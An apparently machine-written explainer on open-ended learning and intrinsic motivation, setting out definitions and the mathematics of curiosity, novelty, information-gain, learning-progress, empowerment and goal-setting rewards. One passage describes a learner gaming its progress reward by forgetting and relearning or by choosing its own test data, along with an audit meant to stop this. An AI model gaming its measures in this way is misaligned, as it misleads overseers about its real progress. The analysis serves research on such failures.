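# Does open-ended learning require intrinsic motivations such as curiosity?

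## What open-ended learning and intrinsic motivation mean

Open-ended learning is learning that keeps producing new skills or knowledge with no fixed final task. Children learn this way, unlike most computer programs. A program that learns noughts and crosses from its wins and losses soon plays perfectly, and further training can't improve it because no other move would score better than the ones it already makes. A child who gets that far finds that every game ends in a draw and, without being asked or given points for it, makes a bigger board or invents a rule about stealing squares.

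Psychologists attribute this sort of behaviour to intrinsic motivation, a tendency to act for the sake of what the learner learns, experiences or can control, whatever the task. Curiosity is a familiar example. Some AI researchers hold that a machine needs such drives to keep learning without limit. Others expect ordinary rewards, prediction or a steady supply of new tasks to be enough. Much of the disagreement is about what "open-ended learning", "intrinsic motivation" and "requires" mean.

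### Agents, rewards and exploration

The argument mostly uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with improvement by trial and error. Barto (2012) explains it plainly in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*. The agent is the part that learns, and its environment is everything it acts on. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. A noughts-and-crosses program might receive 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 the rest of the time. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. The agent learns by adjusting this policy to raise the expected total of future rewards, $r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$, where $\gamma$ is usually a little below 1, so later rewards count for less.

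An agent that always takes the action that has worked best so far may never find a better one, so it also has to explore by trying other actions. Exploration can be purely instrumental, with the agent seeking information only to earn other reward later. Every reinforcement learner needs some instrumental exploration, but there is dispute about whether it is enough for open-ended learning.

In reinforcement learning, Barto explains, the "agent" is only the component of an animal or robot that learns from reward, and its "environment" includes the rest of the body and brain. The machinery that turns events into reward signals, which he calls the critic, is therefore inside the animal's own nervous system. For this reason he warns against picturing reward as something that arrives from outside. The mathematics does not restrict what the critic responds to. A designer can write one that rewards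 food, points or surprising observations, and the same learning algorithm will run on any of them.

### When learning counts as open-ended

A widely used formal definition comes from a group at Google DeepMind. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, imagine a system that turns out a series of artifacts, which could be aircraft designs, game strategies or theorems. An observer watches the series and tries to predict what comes later from what has come so far. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the observer's error in predicting the artifact at time $T$ after seeing everything up to time $t$. The series is novel if, for an observer who stops learning at any time $t$, there is always a harder artifact further on:

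$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

A system's output is learnable to an observer if seeing more of the history always makes a given later artifact easier to predict, so that $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$ whenever $t<t'<T$. The system is open-ended to that observer when its output is both novel and learnable.

Two imaginary televisions illustrate why the definition requires both novelty and learnability. The first shows static. The observer gradually learns the statistics of the static until there is nothing left to learn, so it stops being novel. The second switches every so often to a new, arbitrary channel. It keeps surprising the observer, but the old channels don't help predict the next one, so it isn't learnable.

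Whether a system is open-ended depends on who is observing it and for how long. A system that keeps producing new aircraft designs might be open-ended to an engineering student, but not to a mouse, which couldn't understand them, or to a vastly superior intelligence, which would find nothing new in them. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the Go program that learned by playing against itself, as open-ended to human players because it kept finding strategies that beat them and they could improve by studying it, though only in Go. They also count AdA, an agent that practised on a space of 25 billion simulated task variants, but only for a limited time, since the novelty of what it could do began to level off after about a month of training. The foundation models of 2024, large networks that had learned from fixed datasets, did not qualify, because an observer who had fully modelled the data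 would have nothing more to learn from them.

The definition covers only a system's output, not what made the system produce it. That is useful here because some older definitions settle that question in advance. Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, describes open-ended learning as long periods in which robots and agents "autonomously acquire knowledge and skills" that may later help with a user's tasks. If autonomy is part of the definition, a learner that follows somebody else's syllabus doesn't count, however much it learns. In a later paper, *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023), Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues object that earlier definitions tied the concept to autonomy, intrinsic motivation and abstraction together, which hides what is specific to open-ended learning.

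Sigaud and colleagues propose a definition based on skills. They call a process open-ended if, at any time, it will still produce something new to the observer. An open-ended learner is one whose goals come from such a process, so that it can keep adding to what it can bring about. This definition concerns what a learner can be set to achieve, whereas strategies, texts and game levels can all pass the DeepMind test. It is laxer in another respect, because it has no learnability condition and an undemanding observer could be satisfied with very little. Sigaud and colleagues acknowledge that an agent whose goal is to count to $N$, for ever larger $N$, qualifies. They suggest using stricter observers or requiring new kinds of goals, not only new goals.

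Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, raise a different objection, that an agent could produce novel and learnable behaviour forever without getting better at anything. They propose to measure how much an agent has to know to earn its reward. The "bit-equivalent" of a level of reward is the least information about the environment, on average, that would let an agent choose an action with that expected reward. An environment is open-ended if some agent can make the time average of this quantity keep growing in proportion to time.

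They apply the definition to bandits, problems in which the agent repeatedly picks an action with an unknown payoff. A bandit with ten levers can never meet the definition, because identifying the best lever takes at most about 3.3 bits. Their example that does meet it amounts to an endless row of switches, each with a hidden value drawn from a bell curve centred on −1. The reward is the sum of the values of the switches the agent turns on, plus some noise. Only about one switch in six has a positive value, so the agent must always learn about more switches to earn more.

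### What makes a motivation intrinsic

In psychology, intrinsic motivation means doing something because it is "inherently interesting or enjoyable", a phrase Barto takes from the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci. Extrinsic motivation means doing it for a prize, a grade or a wage. Engineers need something they can compute, and a definition based on enjoyment doesn't give them that. As a working definition, Baldassarre counts a motivation as intrinsic if it can get a learner to acquire knowledge and skills when no extrinsic motivation is at work.

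He illustrates this by comparing curiosity with hunger. Hunger tracks the body's stores, eating is useful immediately, and the hunger returns. Curiosity about an object tracks a change in what the brain knows. The knowledge may be useful only much later, and the curiosity tends to disappear for good once the animal has learned about the object. In a robot, the user's goals take the place of food. "Intrinsic" does not mean "internal", because hunger and curiosity both depend on mechanisms inside the animal and objects outside it.

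*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a broader definition, calling a reward intrinsic if it depends only on what the agent observes in its lifetime and not on hidden facts about the environment. A reward based on a robot's reading of its own battery would qualify. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, divide intrinsic drives into knowledge-based ones, which reward things like surprise or improved prediction, and competence-based ones, which reward an agent for reaching goals it has set itself. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) sorts current methods into curiosity, entropy (roughly, spreading out over many situations) and competency, and proposes that their main purpose is to build a model of the world that lets the agent adapt quickly to new tasks. Barto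 puts more emphasis on reusable skills.

*On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) objects that these motivations are synthetic. A bonus for visiting unfamiliar places gives an agent one more incentive, whereas in theories of human creativity, intrinsic motivation means an interest in the task itself. The objection has more force against the claim that a machine can be creative as a person is than against the claim that it can keep learning, because an engineered bonus may keep a learner going whether or not anything in it resembles interest. "Built-in drive" is a safer name for the engineered version, meaning an intrinsic motivation put directly into the learner's objective as an added reward or a rule for choosing goals.

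Most learning algorithms learn from surprise, in the sense that they adjust when a prediction turns out wrong. Barto points out that this is different from being motivated by surprise. A network that corrects its errors on whatever data it receives has no motivation to seek out data that will surprise it.

### From monkeys with puzzles to curious robots

In the 1940s the leading theory of motivation was Clark Hull's, which held that animals act to reduce bodily needs such as hunger and thirst, or to obtain things they have learned to associate with relief from those needs. The theory could not easily explain why Harry Harlow's rhesus monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles when no food was offered. In 1950 Harlow used the term "intrinsic motivation" for what kept them working.

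A follower of Hull could answer that exploring had led to food before and had become rewarding by association. According to Barto, psychologists came to reject this explanation for two reasons. Children start exploring so soon after birth that they have little time to learn the association. Also, a reward learned by association fades unless the original reward sometimes follows it, while the chance to explore stays rewarding. In 1959, Robert White argued against simply adding a curiosity drive and a manipulation drive to Hull's list. He grouped such urges together as a need to deal effectively with the environment. Daniel Berlyne proposed that novelty, surprise and complexity are among the features that make a situation interesting, and that moderate amounts of them attract the most interest.

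Researchers began applying the idea to machines around 1990. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) described a controller with a predictive model of its world that seeks out situations where it has learned to expect to learn something. His later survey, *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010), illustrates the principle with red boxes that each hold a new, easily learned pattern and blue boxes that each hold random noise. An agent rewarded for improving its predictions ends up opening red boxes. His 1990 version rewarded prediction error itself, so its agent could keep collecting reward from the blue boxes. *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended development in animals, humans, and robots* (2014) credits Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues with extending the approach to robots in 2007.

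### Four meanings of "requires"

A condition is necessary for a result if the result never happens without it, and sufficient if the result always happens with it. Experiments on curiosity mostly test sufficiency. If a robot with a curiosity reward masters a hundred skills, the reward was sufficient given the robot's body, algorithm and environment, but the robot might have done as well without it. To test whether the reward is necessary, researchers have to remove it and run the system again. If learning then collapses, that shows only that this particular design needed the reward.

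The strongest claim is that open-ended learning is impossible in principle without intrinsic motivation. Colas and colleagues report the view of developmental researchers that open-ended repertoires of skills "can only be achieved by autotelic agents", meaning agents that invent, choose and practise their own goals. *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) likewise calls training on many tasks "necessary but not sufficient", and has the agent generate its own goals. A single counterexample would refute this claim, and the row of switches looks like a small one. The only reward there comes from the environment, yet Zhu and Van Roy prove that a modified form of Thompson sampling, a standard method that acts on a random draw from its current beliefs, keeps learning useful things indefinitely. The unmodified method fails because, with endless switches, some larger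 combination always looks better, so it never settles on an action. Zhu and Van Roy designed this environment so that more knowledge always brings more reward, which few real environments guarantee. Setting its own goals doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep learning either, because, as Sigaud and colleagues note, it can keep drawing those goals from the same small set.

A more modest claim is that open-ended learning without an intrinsic drive is possible but too slow to be practical. Schmidhuber says his experiments between 1991 and 2002 showed that intrinsic rewards substantially sped up the pursuit of external goals. Such a speedup doesn't show that learning without the drive is impossible, and it is evidence of a practical need only if it is large. A better test would run the same learner with and without the drive, using several amounts of computing power. If the learner without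 the drive catches up when given ten times the computing power, the drive only makes learning more efficient. It would be reasonable to call the drive a practical requirement if the learner without it fell further behind as the environment became more complex.

People also disagree about whether designers must build the drive in or whether it can emerge from training for something else. Biology fits either description, because a child's curiosity is built in but emerged through evolution. Organisms receive no reward function from nature, as *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* observes, so evolution must have produced their intrinsic preferences. For machines, deleting a curiosity bonus cannot settle the question, because the learner may have acquired a similar tendency from its other rewards. The relevant evidence is how systems that never had such a bonus behave, and in particular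 whether they keep investigating once doing so no longer earns reward. Psychologists raised much the same question about Hull's theory.

A drive like curiosity can be part of the learner or part of the process that trains it. In AdA, the agent earned ordinary rewards for solving tasks, while a separate training procedure acted much like curiosity by favouring the tasks from which the agent stood to learn most. Hughes and colleagues describe a "proxy observer" inside the system that steers it towards novel and learnable material. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, drew a related distinction between open-endedness as a force that might discover intelligence and as a component of an AI. Researchers can test whether the learner itself needs the drive by removing it from the learner, but to test whether the system needs it anywhere, they must also replace the procedure that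 picks the tasks.

*Is this machine playing?* (2026) points out that all these earlier methods still define progress by an engineered signal or generator, such as prediction error, novelty, fitness or reward. But not every such signal should be called an intrinsic motivation. If a reward for winning at Go counted as one, the claim that open-ended learning requires intrinsic motivation could hardly be false, and it would no longer help anyone decide what to build. The term is more useful if it covers signals about what the learner is learning, experiencing or able to control, and excludes signals about whether it has done a task.

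Sigaud and colleagues say that confirming a learner is open-ended would mean waiting forever. Any real example of open-ended learning without intrinsic motivation has therefore been observed only for a limited time, and someone who thinks such motivation is necessary can always predict that the learner will stall later. But a stall is weak evidence that the learner needed intrinsic motivation. Hughes and colleagues attribute AdA's stall to the limited richness of its task space and the size of its network, which would also have limited a curious agent.

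## How curiosity, novelty, empowerment and self-set goals are computed

Most built-in drives put an extra number into the reward. At each step the learner receives

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{ext}} + \beta\, r_t^{\text{int}}.$$

The first term is the extrinsic reward, which may be zero for the robot's whole life. The second is the intrinsic reward, weighted by the constant $\beta$. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm maximises the total. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Fun and Creativity*, describes a curious agent as two learning modules: a predictor that models the agent's experience and a reinforcement learner whose reward is the predictor's learning progress. Other drives differ mainly in the formula for $r^{\text{int}}$, which uses a different quantity in place of learning progress.

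*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) identifies four recurring ingredients of computational curiosity: a predictor that can learn, updates to that predictor from current experience, a reward for its improvement, and actions chosen to earn that reward. Rewards for surprise, for visiting rarely visited places and for control lack the third ingredient, though researchers often group them with curiosity.

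We can try each formula on the same example, a robot in a room with a clock, a television and a toy. The robot already predicts the clock perfectly. The television shows random noise, and the robot's prediction error on it stays at about 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, however long it watches. The toy has four buttons. The robot's error on the toy starts at 0.8 and falls by 0.1 with each trial, reaching 0.2 after six.

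### Prediction error

The simplest curiosity reward is surprise. The robot has a forward model $f$, which takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state. The reward is the distance between the prediction and what actually happens:

$$r_t^{\text{int}} = \lVert s_{t+1} - f(s_t,a_t)\rVert.$$

The robot then adjusts the model to predict better next time. Schmidhuber expected his 1990 version of this reward to produce boredom as well as curiosity. As the model learned a situation, the reward there would shrink, and the controller would move on to something the model couldn't yet predict.

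That works for the toy, which becomes less rewarding with every trial. But the television's reward stays at 0.9, so a robot that maximises prediction error ends up in front of it for good. This is the noisy-TV problem, in which a learner rewarded for surprise is drawn to randomness it can't learn from. A pattern too complicated for the robot's model has the same effect, because the error stays high there too. For example, a radio playing a language the robot couldn't learn would attract it as much as static would.

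One repair is to change what the model has to predict. The intrinsic curiosity module, which Deepak Pathak and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains an inverse model, a network that sees two successive states and guesses which action came between them. To guess well, the network needs features of the scene that the robot's actions affect, and it has no use for the pattern of static on a screen. The module then computes the error on those features, written $\phi(s)$, and not on the raw image:

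$$r_t^{\text{int}} = \lVert \phi(s_{t+1}) - f(\phi(s_t),a_t)\rVert^2.$$

The research agenda *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* describes this as an easy workaround, but it is incomplete. Suppose the robot finds a remote control, and each press replaces the picture with a random new one. The picture now depends on the robot's actions, so the features may well include it, and the error stays high. The filter can also remove things that the robot can't affect but would benefit from predicting, such as the weather.

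### Novelty

A learner can also seek out situations just because it has rarely met them. If $N(s)$ is the number of times it has visited state $s$, a common choice is

$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}},$$

which gives 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. This needs no model of how the world works. Baldassarre therefore separates visit counts from the drives that measure a learner's knowledge, since a counter registers how often a state has occurred and not how well the learner has memorised it.

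Counting breaks down with cameras, because two images are hardly ever identical and almost every state looks new. Random network distillation, which Yuri Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, gets round this with two neural networks. The designer gives the first network random weights and never changes them, so it turns each image into an arbitrary but fixed list of numbers. The second network learns to reproduce those lists for the images that the robot has seen. If $g$ is the fixed network and $\hat g$ the learning one, the reward is the remaining error:

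$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \lVert \hat g(s) - g(s)\rVert^2.$$

The error is small for images like those the robot has seen often and large for unfamiliar ones, so it works as a rough visit count.

Exact counting keeps rewarding the television's static because every frame is new. Random network distillation copes somewhat better. A fixed rule produces the lists from the images, so none of the error comes from chance, and after enough static the second network may learn to copy the rule for static in general. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, compared several rewards on a mixture of grid puzzles, a quarter of which were pure noise. The learner spent about half its training on the noise when they rewarded prediction error, and a quarter when they used random network distillation, the same as if it had chosen puzzles at random.

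A novelty reward can also fail if a designer rescales it within each batch of recent episodes, because this magnifies small differences between them. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* warns that such a reward can keep ranking episodes even as they all become more alike. For example, a robot that had stopped leaving its corner would still get the highest reward for the episode in which it moved the most. Keeping the same scale from one batch to the next prevents this.

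### Information gain

Neither surprise nor novelty distinguishes an observation that teaches the robot something from one that doesn't. Information gain does so by measuring how far the robot's beliefs move. Let $p(\theta\mid D)$ be the probability that the robot gives to each possible model $\theta$ of the world after seeing data $D$. The reward for a new observation $o$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

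$$r^{\text{int}} = \sum_\theta p(\theta\mid D,o)\,\log_2\frac{p(\theta\mid D,o)}{p(\theta\mid D)}.$$

Suppose the robot thinks that a button on the toy is equally likely to have any of four effects. Pressing it once shows which effect it has, so the robot gains $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of information. Pressing it again adds no information. Once the robot has worked out that each dot on the television is black or white at random, it gains no more information from watching, because further frames don't change that belief.

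A designer can also reward information about the current state of the world, $z$, instead of its laws. The robot's uncertainty about its next observation $O$, given its history $h$, has two parts:

$$H(O\mid h) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[H(O\mid z,h)\big] + I(O;Z\mid h).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first part is the uncertainty about the observation that would remain even if the robot knew the state of the world, and the second is how much the observation will reduce the robot's uncertainty about that state. An unexplored corridor and a screen of static may be equally hard to predict, but the second part is large only for the corridor.

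A robot rewarded for information about the state of the world could roll a fair die forever, because every throw supplies $\log_2 6 \approx 2.6$ bits about the die's state. The television also becomes attractive again if the robot's model treats the current picture as part of the state of the world. Rewarding information about the laws avoids this problem, since some number of throws is enough to establish that the die is fair. But if the model is a large neural network, this means keeping a probability distribution over millions of weights, which takes a lot of computation.

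### Learning progress

A cheaper measure is the rate at which the learner's error falls. If $e_t$ is the error on an activity after $t$ trials, the reward for trial $t$ is

$$r_t^{\text{int}} = e_{t-1} - e_t.$$

The robot now gets the most reward from the toy, at 0.1 per trial. It gets none from the clock, because the error there is already zero, and none on average from the television, because the error there never falls. After six trials the robot has received a total reward of 0.6 from the toy, and if the error then stays at 0.2, it has no reason to keep playing.

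The errors have to be measured on new examples. A network that has just trained on one frame of static will usually do better on that frame, which looks like progress but won't help with the next one. Individual errors also fluctuate, so comparing averages is safer. The toy's errors after the first three trials average 0.6 and those after the next three average 0.3, which is again a drop of 0.1 per trial.

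Schmidhuber's 1991 system used an extra network to smooth out the errors. It had a world model, a confidence module that learned how far to trust the model in each situation, a controller that chose actions, and an evaluator that estimated the long-run reward from each action. At every step:

1. The controller picks an action, or with some probability the system picks one at random.
2. The world model predicts the outcome, the agent acts, and the model adjusts to what happened.
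3. The confidence module revises its estimate of the model's reliability in that situation. The improvement, plus any extrinsic reward, is the reward for the step.
4. The evaluator updates its estimate for the action by Q-learning, a standard method that adds the reward just received to the discounted value of the situation that follows.
5. The controller shifts towards the action with the highest estimate.

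The evaluator lets a robot learn to take unrewarding steps, such as crossing the room, to make progress on the other side.

Compression progress is the same idea measured in bits of storage. A model that gives an observation the probability $p$ can record it in $-\log_2 p$ bits, so better predictions shorten the records. If the robot's model at first gives the true result of a button press a probability of 1/4, recording it takes 2 bits, and once the probability rises to 1/2 it takes only 1. The reward is the number of bits the improved model saves on everything the robot has recorded so far. This rewards the robot for explaining old observations as well as new ones, but re-encoding all the data after every update is slow.

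Mittal and Gupta show how a learner could inflate rewards of this kind. If the designer rewards improvements but ignores negative progress, the robot could learn the toy, forget it and learn it again, gaining 0.6 each time it learns. With the signed formula, it would lose 0.6 by forgetting. The robot can also inflate its reward if the designer measures progress on data that the robot has chosen itself. It can then stick to material on which its error is falling while its knowledge of everything else decays. In one of their experiments, progress measured this way was about 40 times the true figure.

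Their repair is a sealed audit, a fixed exam that the learner can neither choose nor train on. If $\mathcal{E}(\theta_t)$ is the model's error on the exam at time $t$, the rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\mathcal{E}(\theta_{t-1}) - \mathcal{E}(\theta_t)\big] = \mathcal{E}(\theta_0) - \mathcal{E}(\theta_T),$$

because all the terms in between cancel. Whatever the robot does along the way, it can't earn more than its true improvement. An exam with a finite number of questions is slightly less secure. The total can then exceed the true improvement by up to $2\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the largest gap, for any model the learner could reach, between its score on those questions and its expected score on all possible ones. For a network big enough to memorise the exam, $\Delta$ is so large that the guarantee means little. When Mittal and Gupta let a network train directly on a 24-item exam,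 its measured error fell by 2.39 while its error on new items rose by 1.50.

The same reasoning limits the reward the robot can get from noise. If each dot on the television is black or white with equal chance, any model needs at least 1 bit per dot on average to record them. A robot that starts out giving black a 90 per cent chance needs about 1.74 bits per dot. It can get the difference of 0.74 bits per dot as reward by correcting its belief, but it can get no more reward after that.

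This limit is a drawback for open-ended learning because it applies to everything in the exam, not only to noise. With a fixed exam, the robot's lifetime reward is finite, so the drive must eventually run out. Someone could keep adding new material, but the terms cancel only while the exam stays the same, so each change would need a new guarantee.

A robot guided by learning progress can also give up on a skill too soon. A difficult skill may show no improvement for the first hundred attempts, and a robot that always practices whatever it is improving at fastest will drop it long before then. Making some choices at random, as Schmidhuber does and as Mittal and Gupta do, occasionally gives such skills another try.

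### Empowerment

Barto suspects that control, more than prediction, drove the evolution of cognition, and that prediction is useful only because it helps with control. For example, people can't change the weather, but a forecast helps them decide when to carry an umbrella. He says Schmidhuber would argue the reverse, that control arises from the effort to predict, and he leaves the question open.

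Empowerment is a measure of control that Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2005. It treats the world as a channel through which an agent sends messages to itself, with actions going in and later observations coming out, and asks how many bits can get through. In state $s$, for an action $A$ and next state $S'$,

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a\mid s)} I(A;S'\mid s), \qquad I(A;S'\mid s) = H(S'\mid s) - H(S'\mid A,s).$$

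This $\mathcal{E}$ is unrelated to the exam error above. The first entropy is large when many different things could happen next. The second is large when the robot can't predict what will happen even after choosing its action. The maximum is taken over all possible ways of choosing actions, so empowerment measures what the robot could do rather than what it usually does.

The toy's four buttons reliably produce four different outcomes, so the first entropy can reach $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits while the second is zero, which gives an empowerment of 2 bits. For the television, the first entropy is huge, but the second is just as large because the robot's actions don't affect the picture, so empowerment is zero. It is also zero for the clock, since only one thing can happen next. Empowerment is lower when control is unreliable: if each of the toy's buttons produced its own outcome only 70 per cent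 of the time, and otherwise one of the other three at random, it would fall to about 0.64 bits.

In practice a robot can estimate empowerment with an inverse model $q$, which guesses the action from the states before and after it. If $\pi$ is the robot's policy, the reward is

$$r_t^{\text{int}} = \log_2 q(a_t\mid s_t,s_{t+1}) - \log_2 \pi(a_t\mid s_t).$$

Suppose the robot presses the four buttons equally often. An inverse model that always identifies the right button gives a reward of $0-(-2)=2$ bits. In front of the television, the inverse model does no better than chance, so the reward is $-2-(-2)=0$. On average, this estimate never exceeds the true value. At the toy it starts low because the inverse model hasn't yet learned what the buttons do, even though the true value there is 2 bits from the start.

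Empowerment measured only one step ahead can miss control that an agent has over several steps. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an agent that makes two yes-or-no choices and sees a signal only if they differ. The first choice has no immediate effect, and the second on its own gives no information about the signal, so one-step empowerment is zero. Together the two choices fully determine the signal, so two-step empowerment is 1 bit. Measuring empowerment over several actions at once therefore captures this control, but it requires considering many more possibilities.

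A more serious failure, which the agenda calls "camping on a toy", is that the robot has no reason to leave a toy it has mastered, because the toy still offers 2 bits. A notebook would give an even higher reward, because the robot could fill it with random symbols, each a lasting record of a free choice. With continuous movements, the reward can grow without limit as the robot swings its arm more widely, unless the designer restricts the range and adds a little noise.

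The agenda suggests that no change to the agent itself is likely to stop camping, and it proposes changing the environment instead. Every action would use energy, and running low would make a robot's motors less reliable, which would reduce its empowerment. The robot would therefore have to leave the toy occasionally to recharge. Other agents might also help by interfering with the toy, but not if they were predictable or if each stayed with its own toy. Neither remedy addresses the separate safety problems of an agent that seeks control.

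A related method, DIAYN ("diversity is all you need"), rewards a robot for skills that an observer could tell apart. At the start of each episode the robot draws a skill number $z$ at random, and a classifier $q$ predicts the number from the states the robot visits. The reward is $\log_2 q(z\mid s) - \log_2 p(z)$, which can reach 3 bits when there are eight equally likely skills. The robot can get the full reward by holding eight slightly different poses, one for each skill, without leaving its starting place. The formula doesn't specify what the skills are for or in what order to use them.

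### Goals the agent sets itself

An autotelic agent gives its skills a purpose by choosing goals. For this it needs a way to describe a goal and a way to tell how close it has come. Colas and colleagues accordingly define a goal as a pair $g=(z_g,R_g)$, in which $z_g$ is a compact description and $R_g$ is a function that scores progress. Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017), in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, give the example of a robot that pushes a ball. If the robot wants to move the ball by $g$ and actually moves it by $d$, the score is

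$$R_g = e^{-\lVert g-d\rVert^2},$$

which is 1 for a perfect push and close to 0 for a bad miss. The agent then repeats a loop:

1. It observes the scene and samples a goal, favouring goals on which it has recently improved fastest.
2. It uses its memory of past attempts to find the behaviour most likely to reach the goal, varies it a little and tries it.
3. It records the outcome and scores it with $R_g$.
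4. It compares the score with its earlier scores on similar goals. Any improvement is the intrinsic reward, which it uses to update its rule for choosing goals.
5. It stores the attempt for use with other goals.

The loop measures learning progress in competence instead of prediction. In earlier work by Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), learning progress guided the choice of experiments directly. Forestier and colleagues argue that goals organise exploration better because so many actions achieve nothing. For instance, most movements a wheeled robot could make never touch the ball.

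The fifth step lets the agent learn from failure. A robot that tries to push the ball right but sends it left can still learn one way to push it left. Colas and colleagues describe a common version, hindsight relabelling, in which the agent rescores an old attempt as though it had been pursuing a different goal.

An agent that sets its own goals may choose impossible ones. The robot in the room might try to make the television show a particular picture, and it would always fail. Choosing goals by progress deals with most such cases. Forestier and colleagues illustrate this with five imaginary problems. Three can be learned at different speeds, so the agent starts with the quickest and turns to the others as its progress slows. It ignores the fourth, on which its competence never changes. The fifth is like predicting a die roll, where chance produces some apparent progress, but too little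 for the agent to practise it much.

A deeper limitation is that somebody has to supply the range of possible goals. In the experiments of Forestier and colleagues, the engineer did this. Colas and colleagues say a fully autotelic agent would learn how to represent goals, which goals are possible, which to choose, and how to score them. The simplest agents they call autotelic learn only which goals to choose. If a designer describes a robot's goals as positions of the toy, the robot will never set itself the goal of taking the clock apart. Some agents learn their own goal descriptions from images they have seen, but these goals are likely to resemble what the agent already knows. In PowerPlay, a system described in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, the agent goes further and generates its own questions in pursuit of compression progress.

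It can also be unclear whether an agent sets its own goals. Agent57, a program that plays video games, adjusts the balance between its curiosity reward and the game's score before each episode. Colas and colleagues point out that Agent57 is autotelic, meaning it sets its own goals, if one counts the mechanism that makes this adjustment as part of the agent.

### Combining the drives

The drives differ most over the television and over a toy that the robot has already mastered.

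| Reward for | Clock | Television | Toy while learning | Toy once mastered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8, falling to 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Rarely visited states | Near 0 | High, if each frame counts as new | Falling | Near 0 |
| Information about the world's laws | 0 | Near 0 after a while | Positive | Near 0 |
| Learning progress | 0 | 0 on average | 0.1 a trial | 0 |
| Empowerment | 0 | 0 | 2 bits | 2 bits |

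The drives fail in different situations, so a designer might hope to use one to cover another's failures. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of DIAYN, which on its own lets a robot stay near its starting point. A novelty reward would spread the robot's skills out across the room. Similarly, adding information gain to prediction error would make the unexplored corridor more rewarding than the static.

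Adding one drive to another can also cancel part of it. Expected surprise is roughly $H(S'\mid A,s)$, the term that empowerment subtracts. If the designer weights the two equally, their sum is $H(S'\mid s)$, the variety of what might happen next, which is higher for the television than for anything else in the room.

Even a well-chosen mixture of drives may stop producing anything new. The agenda gives the example of an agent that can change the pixels of an image. With empowerment alone, the agent might change them at random and produce something that looks like static. A reward for structure, measured by how well one part of the image predicts another, rules out both static and blank images, but the agent might then draw the same checkerboard every time. The agenda therefore adds a reward for diversity and a penalty for pointless changes, such as flicking one pixel on and off. It concludes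 that the agent could still find a limited family of controllable, structured images and cycle through them indefinitely. On this view, open-ended learning also needs a growing supply of challenges. The agenda proposes testing combinations of drives in a predator-and-prey world with limited energy, a controllable toy and a noisy television. Until someone runs those tests, the case for its combinations rests mainly on analysis.

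### The designer's reward

All these methods still give the learner a number that a designer has defined. *Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning* (2022) argues that the resulting behaviour is unlike curiosity, because rewarding a learner for reaching a situation encourages it to go back there. Someone who becomes curious on one page of a detective story and finds the answer on another has no particular wish to return to the page that raised the question. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) proposes this curiosity about a particular question as an alternative to intrinsic reward.

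The objection about going back to the toy is strongest against empowerment, which does keep the robot there. It is weaker against learning progress, because that reward disappears once the robot has learned what it can. But a reinforcement learner's estimates take time to adjust, so the robot may keep returning for a while after the reward is gone. Baldassarre notes that fading rewards make the learning problem harder because the target keeps changing.

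Barto replies that evolution plays the same part in animals as the designer does in artificial agents. He describes simulations in which Satinder Singh and colleagues searched through possible reward functions and judged each by the evolutionary fitness, across many environments, of the agents that learned from it. Rewards for behaviour that was useful in almost every environment could produce fitter agents than rewards tied narrowly to survival and reproduction. Barto concludes that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards lie on a continuum.

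A reward can arguably be the learner's own even if somebody else wrote it, since a child didn't choose to be curious either. This argument is less help to an engineer, who must also decide which features the robot predicts, which states count as different and which goals it can describe. Evolution had many generations to correct bad choices of this kind, whereas an engineer often discovers them when the robot keeps watching a television because it can't predict what will appear next.

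## Theoretical arguments for and against a built-in drive

Built-in drives can go wrong in many ways, so a designer needs a good reason to add one. The usual reason is that the rewards for doing a task are often too rare to learn from.

### Rewards that are rare or used up

Suppose a lock has two buttons and opens after 20 correct presses in a row. Any wrong press sends it back to the start. The learner gets a reward of 1 when the lock opens and 0 before that. If it presses buttons at random, each attempt has a 1 in $2^{20}$ chance of success, so it will need about a million attempts on average. A lock that required 40 correct presses would take about a trillion. Simple reinforcement learners start out pressing more or less at random, and they can't improve before the first success because both buttons have only ever led to a reward of zero.

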